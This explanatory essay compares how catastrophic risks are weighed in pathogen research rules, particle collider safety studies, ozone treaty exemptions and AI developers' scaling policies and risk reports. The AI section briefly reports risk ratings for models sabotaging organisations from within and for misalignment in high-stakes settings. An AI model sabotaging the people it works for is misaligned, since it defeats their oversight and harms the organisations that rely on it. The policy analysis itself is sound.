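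The panel reviewed only a handful of projects. That might mean such research was rare, or that funders referred too little of it. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because they didn't see the proposals that funders chose not to refer.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan increased the pressure for stricter rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that a policy issued in May 2024 required special review for more experiments than before, but fewer than an earlier proposal had covered. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but complained that the public wouldn't get details of the research under review, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Many scientists who had opposed tighter controls also welcomed the policy.

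The policy formally took effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy. Several experts said the wording was vague enough to stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. About half of the 40 projects the government paused concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

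The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, helping it resist treatment and recreating one that no longer exists. The ban can apply to any pathogen, whereas earlier rules relied on lists.

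A single independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, reviews research that might fall under the ban and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. It checks that the project stays outside the banned category, using an assessment of risks and benefits that the researchers and their institution prepare. The policy replaces the 2024 rules and the 2017 guidance, and it doesn't require anyone to show that no safer method exists. This omission makes no difference for banned work, but a project just outside the ban could now go ahead even if a safer method would produce the same knowledge.

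Even under the ban, a footnote to the policy's definition of banned research calls for weighing the potential benefit of medical treatments and vaccines against the possible harm, but doesn't explain how. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same experiment is banned because they expect different benefits from it. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

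The policy also leaves large gaps. It does not cover most privately funded research, and the government says that stopping all such work would require new legislation. Purely computational research, including using software to design new pathogens, remains legal and eligible for funding unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the organism. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

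The government planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the new review system is running.

### Who should judge the benefits

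Microbiologists object that stopping the research also harms people. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but warns that the policy's broad categories will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to invest in safer facilities and better training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins who had welcomed the 2024 policy, thinks this one is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

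These objections are strongest where the risk is low, as with most tuberculosis research, or where Gryphon found no substitute for an experiment. They are weaker for experiments that make bird flu more contagious, which Lipsitch and Inglesby singled out in 2014 as the clearest case of risk exceeding benefit. The two never asked for a permanent end to all the research the pause covered.

Critics of the research also object that the people who stand to gain from it have been judging its value. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no personal stake to direct the assessment, just as scientists don't review their own papers. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and received NIH money. NIH commissioned Gryphon's study while funding the experiments, and under the 2017 framework funders decided which proposals the panel would see. None of this shows that the estimates were dishonest.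 Fouchier also knew his laboratory's precautions better than his critics did, and Gryphon had to interview laboratory researchers because nobody else knew how those researchers worked.

The new review body takes the final recommendation away from the funders, but researchers still make the first judgement. Before applying for money, they must state in writing whether their work might fall under the ban. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers answer no. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

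These penalties could reverse the bias. Under the old system, researchers won grants by describing their projects as safe and useful. Now a researcher who is unsure may drop a useful study to protect their career, and the patients who would have benefited never learn of it. A regulator could watch for this by publishing how many proposals researchers withdraw and which diseases they concern. The policy requires an annual public report on the review body's recommendations, but that report won't include studies that nobody proposes.

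## Particle colliders and a very small chance of destroying the Earth

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have at least some record of past accidents, but no particle collider has caused the kind of disaster that critics fear, so physicists have to estimate the risk from theory and astronomy.

The dispute began with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. RHIC smashes gold nuclei together to recreate the hot matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. In 1999, some readers of *Scientific American* feared that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but mentioned a speculative particle called a strangelet, as Johnson (2016) recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

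Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, and a strangelet would also contain a third, the strange quark. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb one nucleus after another until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that such a disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make such a lump, and the lump had the negative charge needed to attract nuclei. They considered each of these conditions unlikely.

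### What the Moon and stars can rule out

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years, some with more energy than RHIC's beams. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost stationary and survive.

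They instead considered the rare collisions between two cosmic rays in space, which could also produce slow-moving strangelets. These would drift into the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, that limits RHIC's risk to 1 in 500 million a year.

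Jaffe and colleagues calculated limits from the Moon using several assumptions about which collisions make strangelets.

| Evidence and assumption | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years |
|---|---|
| Moon: iron nuclei at the energy of an older accelerator | 1 in 50 billion |
| Moon: iron nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 500,000 |
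| Moon: gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them quickly | 1 in 50 million |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them very slowly | 1 in 500,000 |

These are upper limits that depend heavily on the assumptions, and the true risk may be zero. For collisions of lead nuclei at the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller, which implies a weaker limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year. If iron nuclei can make strangelets as well as lead can, the limit falls by a factor of about 100 billion.

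With the LHC, public concern shifted to microscopic black holes, which some theories predicted the collider could make. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three successive arguments that Giddings and Mangano gave in response. First, physicists expected the black holes to evaporate immediately, as several theories predict, though nobody had observed such evaporation. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have captured those made by cosmic rays, without being destroyed. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

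RHIC began operating in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009. Neither has caused a disaster, but this is weak evidence about tiny risks. Twenty safe years rule out only a yearly risk above about 15%, by the statistical rule used for laboratory infections. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reports that RHIC hadn't produced any strangelets by 2007, which is more informative because harmless strangelets should be easier to make than dangerous ones. Later theoretical work strengthened the case that the disaster is impossible.

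### Posner's calculation

None of the safety studies compared the risk with the benefits. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote widely on law and economics, did so in *Catastrophe* (2004) and summarised the calculation in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion. Parson explains that this figure counts six billion deaths, doubles the number to allow for future lives, and values each life at $50,000. Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction each year, which gives an expected loss of $60 million a year. He put the scientific benefit at $250 million a year, which he called a "wild guess." The table covers ten years of operation and uses a discount rate of 3% a year.

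| Item | Present value, $ million |
|---|---|
| Scientific benefit, $250 million a year | +2,133 |
| Construction | −600 |
| Running costs, $130 million a year | −1,109 |
| Balance before the extinction risk | +424 |
| Extinction risk, $60 million a year | −512 |
| Final balance | −88 |

RHIC therefore fails, but only narrowly. It would pass if the benefit were $261 million a year or the yearly risk were 1 in 13 million. Changing the two guesses by a factor of ten in each direction gives these balances, in billions of dollars:

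| Yearly benefit | Risk of 1 in 100 million | Risk of 1 in 10 million | Risk of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | −1.5 | −2.0 | −6.6 |
| $250 million | +0.4 | −0.1 | −4.7 |
| $2.5 billion | +19.6 | +19.1 | +14.5 |

RHIC passes at every level of risk in the bottom row and fails at every level in the top row, where it would be a waste of money even if it were perfectly safe. The probability of destroying the Earth changes the result only in the middle row. Posner suspected that the true benefit to society was close to zero, since the research mainly satisfies physicists' curiosity.

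Posner's probability isn't really an estimate of the danger either. According to Parson, he chose a figure between two published limits, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million a year. Using the lower limit cuts the cost of the risk from $512 million to $10 million, and RHIC passes the cost-benefit test. But Posner had also reduced the usual value of a life about a hundredfold because the risk was so small, and Parson finds his reasons unconvincing. Restoring the usual value raises the $10 million to about $1 billion, and RHIC fails again. Parson concludes that people are more likely to use numbers this flexible to justify a decision than to guide it.

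*Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, a 2008 post on the Practical Ethics blog, took a more favourable view of the LHC, which opponents were then suing to stop. It argued that a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth taking if the collider would otherwise improve every human life by slightly more than one part in a billion. It suggested that particle physics had already produced benefits that large through inventions such as the World Wide Web, which began at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC. But the Web was developed to manage information at CERN and didn't require risky collisions. Commenters also pointed out that CERN could study the danger for longer and still get nearly all the benefits later. In that case, the risk should be weighed only against the value of getting the results sooner.

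### How small a risk is small enough

The Brookhaven panel's first report said that limits on the risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent objected, and the panel removed the phrase, strengthened the limits tenfold and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. By then the US government had authorised RHIC, partly on the strength of the first report. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent wrote that he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get authorisation again.

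Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, about six billion, to get the maximum number of expected deaths. This was 120 for Dar and colleagues' main limit of 1 in 50 million over ten years, and 60,000 for the panel's weakest revised limit. Kent argued that no government would approve RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd", but without it a regulator has no way to compare a tiny risk of extinction with a larger risk of a smaller accident.

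Kent derived an acceptable limit from British rules for radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 1 in a million a year. The accidents those rules covered might kill about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so its probability should be a billion times lower, or well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower the limit to 10⁻²².

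This reasoning leaves out the benefits of the research, and Kent accepts that including them might justify a higher limit. But it shows that physicists' standards were far from those governments apply elsewhere. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed accepting any risk smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't justify those deaths by pointing out that many more people die naturally.

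The people judging the risk also had a stake in the answer. Brookhaven chose its own panel, and Dar's team worked at CERN, which was planning similar experiments. Jaffe, who led the panel, suggested in an interview that the director had commissioned the study because ignoring an "absurd" question would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. Johnson finds that American law leaves agencies to decide whether their own experiments are safe enough, and wants courts to review such decisions. Kent wants experts with no stake in an experiment to help agree on risk limits before anyone proposes it.

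### When the safety argument is wrong

A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ seems achievable for some dangers. The panel estimated a chance below 2 in 10³⁶ that RHIC would trigger a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because cosmic rays have already produced so many similar collisions. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned in a talk a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for black holes at the LHC.

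Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should be this confident. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the reported figure. Replacing the report's one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total by only 0.1%.

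The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected calculation still put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year.

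NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which carried plutonium past the Earth in 1999, is another example. Johnson reports that NASA put the chance of a software error sending it off course at 3 in a trillion. Weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost a different spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used imperial units instead of metric ones.

Physicists reply that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the disaster likely, a good point that Jaffe and colleagues had largely made before Ord's paper appeared. To get around the limits on risk inferred from the Moon and stars, a critic has to assume strangelets with very unusual properties, and those properties wouldn't make RHIC any more likely to produce one. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, possible flaws would hardly affect the total risk.

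The disagreement is therefore about the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if it were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Physicists may well be right that the chance is far lower, since several unlikely things would all have to be true. But the same misunderstanding of quarks could affect more than one of the judgements that these things are unlikely.

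### AI uses with almost no estimated risk

Suppose a tutoring model brings benefits of $100 million a year and its developer estimates its catastrophic risk at one in a billion. That is $100 billion of benefit for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, far above the $3 billion of the drug-design model in the earlier example. Now suppose that each model's safety argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. This adds about one in a million to each model's risk. The tutoring model's ratio falls to about $100 million and the drug-design model's to $2.4 billion, so the drug-design model ranks first.

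The noise in ratio estimates discussed earlier can push a ratio up or down, but when a reported risk is close to zero, allowing for a flawed argument almost always raises the estimated risk. Ignoring possible flaws can also make the total risk look too low. A regulator who approved 1,000 uses like the tutoring model would record a combined risk of 1 in a million, when the true figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

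If even tiny probabilities of catastrophe count, a regulator might seem to need to ban everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that people's probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of advanced AI as a whole, but some individual uses may have tiny risks. Ord and colleagues offer a better answer for those uses. Dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, so it is no more dangerous than not dropping it. The same may be true of a model that only writes advertisements, but not of a tutoring model that can explain virology.

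A regulator could therefore set a minimum risk figure for each kind of model, based on what could happen if its safety argument failed, and require developers to justify anything lower. AI developers would find a lower figure harder to justify than physicists did, because AI models have no natural safety record comparable to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions.

A second, independent safety argument would reduce the risk. The tutoring model's developer might show both that the model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon and that its safeguards block such requests. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed in one case in 10,000, and the added risk would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million. The tutoring model would rank first again, with a ratio of about $9 billion. This calculation holds only if the two arguments don't rely on the same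 test of the model's abilities.

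## Exemptions from the ozone treaty for uses judged essential

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They then had to decide who could keep using the chemicals after each deadline. They exempted uses that needed the chemical and had no good substitute. Governments can count the tonnes of these chemicals, whereas nobody could measure the danger from a particle collider. But they didn't calculate how much benefit each tonne would bring.

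### Two tests of need

The treaty's member countries adopted a test for "essential" uses in 1992. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce more of the chemical only if existing stocks are insufficient and users have taken all economically feasible steps to limit use and emissions.

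In 1997 the parties adopted an easier test for methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers put into the soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and diseases. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use is "critical" if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and no feasible alternative suits the crop and the local circumstances. Strawberry growers could therefore seek an exemption on the grounds of market disruption, without having to show that society needed them to function. Developed countries must also show that they have research programmes to develop and introduce alternatives.

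The country applying for a critical-use exemption decides for itself whether the disruption would be significant. The treaty's expert advisers judge only the alternatives and the other conditions.

### Asthma inhalers

Asthma inhalers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel the drug into the lungs. Developed countries stopped producing CFCs for most purposes in 1996, but the treaty's parties kept granting exemptions for inhalers while companies developed versions that used other propellants or dry powder. The American exemption fell from 1,000 tonnes for 2007 to 92 tonnes for 2010. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and China's exemption then fell from 972 tonnes for 2010 to 183 tonnes for 2015.

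Some of the new inhalers were patented and cost more than the old ones, so poor patients might be unable to afford an available alternative. *Economics of 'Essential Use Exemptions' for Metered-dose Inhalers under the Montreal Protocol* (DeCanio and Norman, 2007) concluded that government policies and private programmes could get the new inhalers to these patients without compromising their treatment. When price is the only obstacle to a safer product, a regulator can therefore press for help with the cost instead of allowing more of the dangerous one.

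### One round, from application to production

The American exemption for 2016, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes in the Federal Register (2015), shows how the process works. In May 2013 EPA invited methyl bromide users to apply. Applicants had to report how much they used, whether alternatives were feasible, what research they were doing and how they limited emissions. EPA compared their answers with government and academic data and consulted the Department of Agriculture. It turned down every application except those for Californian strawberries and dry-cured pork. It found feasible alternatives for all the rejected applicants, who included golf course superintendents and growers of tomatoes, peppers, almonds and other crops in several states.

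In January 2014 the United States nominated 231.54 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberries and 3.24 tonnes for pork. The treaty's methyl bromide committee, a group of technical experts that reports to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), sent questions in March and gave its interim recommendations in May. According to TEAP (2004), the parties had asked for one of three answers on each outstanding nomination: "recommend", "not recommend" or "unable to assess". The committee can also recommend a smaller amount. In November the parties approved the full 234.78 tonnes, minus available stocks, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/6*.

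EPA then deducted existing stock. Companies still held 158 tonnes produced before the 2005 deadline, and EPA judged 5% of this, or 7.9 tonnes, to be available. Another 86.3 tonnes made for critical uses in 2014 hadn't sold. That left 140.5 tonnes of new production, 40% less than the parties had approved. EPA divided it among four companies in proportion to their historical shares.

### Requested, nominated and granted

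The United States consumed 25,528 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) lists what the country nominated for exemption and what the parties granted after the 2005 deadline.

| Year of use | US nomination (tonnes) | Granted (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 |
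| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 |

The parties usually granted more than 80% of the nomination, but growers had asked their own government for much more than it nominated. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* (Wolverton, 2014) reports the shares of strawberry growers' requests that EPA included in its nominations, which imply that growers requested about 2,400 tonnes for 2007. The government nominated 1,734 tonnes and the parties granted 1,476, so EPA cut more than twice as much as the parties did. Florida's growers requested about 580 tonnes every year from 2006 to 2010, while EPA reduced its nomination for them from 296 tonnes to 163.

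Exemptions lasted only a year or two, so users had to keep proving their need as alternatives improved. The United States nominated 17 sectors for 2006 but only one for 2017. Developed countries together submitted over 140 nominations for 2005, totalling 18,700 tonnes of methyl bromide. The only nomination for 2025 was for 2.85 tonnes to treat young strawberry plants on Canada's Prince Edward Island. The committee's interim report recommended the full amount, and the parties granted it in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. In June 2025 Canada cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

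### Did growers overstate their need?

EPA predicted that switching from methyl bromide to the best alternative would reduce a typical Californian strawberry grower's harvest by 14% and revenue after operating costs from $5,484 an acre to $702. Wolverton, an EPA economist, compared these predictions with later evidence and found that the predicted harvest loss was probably too high. In some field trials the alternative did as well as methyl bromide. With no harvest loss, the grower would lose only about $620 an acre, or 11% of revenue after operating costs. The committee later suggested that an alternative isn't financially feasible if it cuts this revenue by more than about 15% to 20%, so the grower's case for an exemption depended on the predicted harvest loss.

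Some earlier studies had predicted that an immediate ban would end strawberry growing in northern California. Under the gradual phase-out, the state's strawberry acreage continued to grow. Mayfield and Norman (2012), in *Moving away from methyl bromide*, also compared predictions with results and suggested that growers might have made requests strategically, since each year's request could affect the next. Demand was also lower than expected in 2014, when about a fifth of the methyl bromide produced or imported for critical uses went unsold.

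None of this proves that growers deliberately exaggerated. EPA chose cautious figures because results from studies of the alternatives varied widely. California restricted several alternatives to protect health, and new diseases appeared in some fields after growers switched, so some growers went back to methyl bromide every third year. The exemptions may also have prevented some of the predicted losses.

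American companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the country's entire exemption for 2005, yet the United States still produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses that year. The environmental group NRDC objected in *Chemical Companies Rake in Millions Producing Unnecessary Ozone-Depleting Chemical* that stocks had exceeded farmers' critical needs every year since 2005. But the treaty lets each country decide how much of its stock to count as available. EPA replied in its rules that it can't force private distributors to sell to critical users, and that stocks may be in the wrong part of the country. For 2013 it counted none of the stock as available.

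### Need compared with benefit per tonne

To rank uses by benefit per unit, the parties would have needed to know how much a kilogram of methyl bromide was worth for each crop. EPA assumed that strawberry growers applied 175 pounds an acre and predicted that they would lose $4,782 an acre without it, which makes each kilogram worth about $60 to the grower. If the alternative caused no harvest loss, a kilogram would be worth only about $8. Strawberries could therefore have ranked near the top or near the bottom, depending on which field trials the parties believed.

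When it was clear whether a use had a good substitute, the parties could decide on an exemption without putting a price on an asthma patient's breathing and comparing it with the harm from extra ultraviolet light. As with the virus experiments, the dangerous option adds little benefit if a substitute works almost as well, so almond growers couldn't win an exemption by citing their sales.

But a test of need can't rank two uses that both pass. Suppose each needs 10 tonnes, and a kilogram is worth $60 to one and $20 to the other. If only 10 tonnes are available, giving them all to the first use brings $200,000 more benefit than splitting them equally.

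It also doesn't limit the total. The parties aimed to reduce exemptions over time, but they had no fixed quantity to divide, so the total could grow with each exemption that passed. The campaign group PANNA pointed out that American use had already fallen to 7,674 tonnes in 2002. The exemption for 2005 was about a quarter larger than that.

The United States left part of the choice between uses to the market. EPA set one limit for use on soil and another for use on stored goods, and let users within each group compete for the supply, because dividing it by crop would have been hard to administer. Kim, Faulkner and Widawsky (2003) had studied how much American farmers might save if the exemptions were tradable permits.

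Economists have criticised the test because it is based mainly on users' losses. DeCanio and Norman (2005), in *Economics of the "Critical Use" of Methyl Bromide under the Montreal Protocol*, also estimated how much governments were willing to pay to protect the ozone layer. They found that users would lose less than countries claimed in their nominations because of market effects. For example, if every grower harvests less, prices rise and make up part of the loss. They concluded that the phase-out could proceed with considerably fewer exemptions than countries had requested.

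Whether an alternative is feasible can also depend on local rules. Strawberry nurseries in other countries had replaced methyl bromide, but Prince Edward Island wouldn't allow the main chemical substitutes because of concerns about groundwater. California's limits on substitutes also helped its growers qualify for exemptions. There were good reasons for these rules, but they allowed one government's choice about local pollution to add to ozone depletion, which harms everyone.

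### What would change for AI

A tonne of CFCs does similar harm to the ozone layer wherever it is released, so the parties could add up exemptions from different countries and see whether the total was falling. This measure was imperfect for methyl bromide, because between 20% and 90% of the gas escapes from soil covered with ordinary plastic sheeting, and emissions per tonne produced therefore vary widely. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable unit, and a regulator could approve fewer models each year while the total risk rose.

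Methyl bromide is also used up. Once a grower has put a kilogram into a strawberry field, nobody can use it on a golf course. After a regulator approves an AI model for one purpose, other customers can still use it for different purposes. A test of need, like the classes of practice in radiation protection, would therefore have to cover an ability and a form of access rather than a whole model.

If ten companies offer equally capable models for drug design, each model has nine substitutes, so none is essential on its own, even though drug developers may need one of them. The treaty avoided this problem by judging uses first and dividing production among companies afterwards. An AI regulator could do the same, but would have to decide how many suppliers drug design needs.

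The market disruption criterion would also work badly for AI, because it measures what people lose when a product they already use disappears. Removing a companion chatbot with 100 million users would easily count as disruptive, but withholding a drug-design model that nobody has used yet would not, even if that model would save many more lives. The essential-use test would be fairer to the new model because it considers health and safety, but the regulator would have to rely on the developer's forecast of what the model will achieve.

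The process would also have to be much faster for AI. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* puts the length of a round at up to three years. Strawberry growers could tolerate that because they plant in much the same way every season. An AI developer that applied in 2023 could have waited until 2026 for an answer about a model its customers had long since replaced.

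## How AI companies weigh their own benefits against catastrophic risk

AI developers in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether a model's benefits justify its catastrophic risk. Strawberry growers, by contrast, had to convince their government and then the ozone treaty's members before they could keep using methyl bromide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a written policy that requires it to explain its own decisions about benefits and catastrophic risk in public.

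### From a promise to pause to a weighing of benefits

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a limit on catastrophic risk. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company defined levels of capability and matched each with safeguards meant to keep that risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

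Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Anthropic now plans to adopt some safeguards whatever its rivals do. It recommends stricter ones for the whole industry but won't promise to follow them alone.

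Under the new policy, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits instead of applying a ceiling on risk. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and its riskiest internal ones. Each report must contain a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

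Stricter rules apply when Anthropic relies on marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risk other developers already impose. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and uses this argument partly to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

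Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, keeps all these rules. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. Internal checking has become a little looser, because version 3.4 calls only for internal feedback rather than feedback from "separate internal reviewers", as version 3.0 did.

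Anthropic's own rating of the risk determines which procedure applies. Executives who conclude that the industry's risk is low don't need the board's approval, so they can avoid extra scrutiny by rating the risk low. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between two Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but it can wait until the next report to weigh the benefits against them. Radiation regulators require that comparison before a new product goes on sale.

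The policy restores a limit on risk in one situation. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development, regardless of the benefits, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But AI companies keep their strongest models secret for a while, so clear evidence about every competitor will be hard to get.

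### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) under the new policy assessed four threats. The company rated the risk that its models would sabotage an organisation from within as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they would help small groups make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

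Anthropic then described three ways in which it benefits society by being a leading AI company. It puts extra effort into especially beneficial uses, such as science, education and healthcare. It develops safety practices, makes them cheaper and hopes other developers and lawmakers will adopt them. It also informs the public and policymakers about what AI can do and how it could go wrong. Its examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits, published methods for training and testing models, and its support for California's AI safety law.

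Anthropic set out to count only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole. That is the right comparison, as it was for the virus experiments, but its examples don't meet this standard. It reported that more than 10,000 scientists had used some of its research tools in the previous 28 days, without estimating how many would otherwise have done the same work with a rival's model.

Anthropic also admitted that it might be speeding up its competitors. They can train their models on Claude's answers, which breaks Anthropic's terms of service, or work out Anthropic's methods by studying its models. Its commercial success also attracts more investment to AI. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic suggested that faster progress could also reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. It called these effects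 "inherently difficult to quantify" and a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

In a two-sentence determination, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities. Anthropic gave no figure for the benefits or for the risks they had to outweigh.

The caveat could easily matter more than everything else in the report. Suppose other developers' models create a catastrophic risk of 1% a year, or 10,000 in a million, and Anthropic's own models add 10 in a million. If Anthropic's example raises the other developers' risk by a hundredth, to 1.01%, that adds another 100 in a million. If the spread of its safety practices also cuts their risk by two hundredths, that removes 200 in a million. Anthropic would then lower the total risk by 90 in a million. If the sizes of those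 two effects were swapped, it would raise the total by 110 in a million. The direct risk from Anthropic's own models hardly affects the result, yet the report spends more than 70 pages on direct risks and about five on acceleration and benefits.

A single determination for the whole company also can't show which uses deserve a risk allowance. It is like an ethics board's decision to judge all of a hospital's studies together, so that one excellent trial makes up for a dangerous and useless one. The policy calls for an assessment of each model but lets Anthropic group similar models.

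### Higher risk and the same conclusion in August

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the new name for the sabotage threat, from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The rating for automated research was now "low", with less confidence than before.

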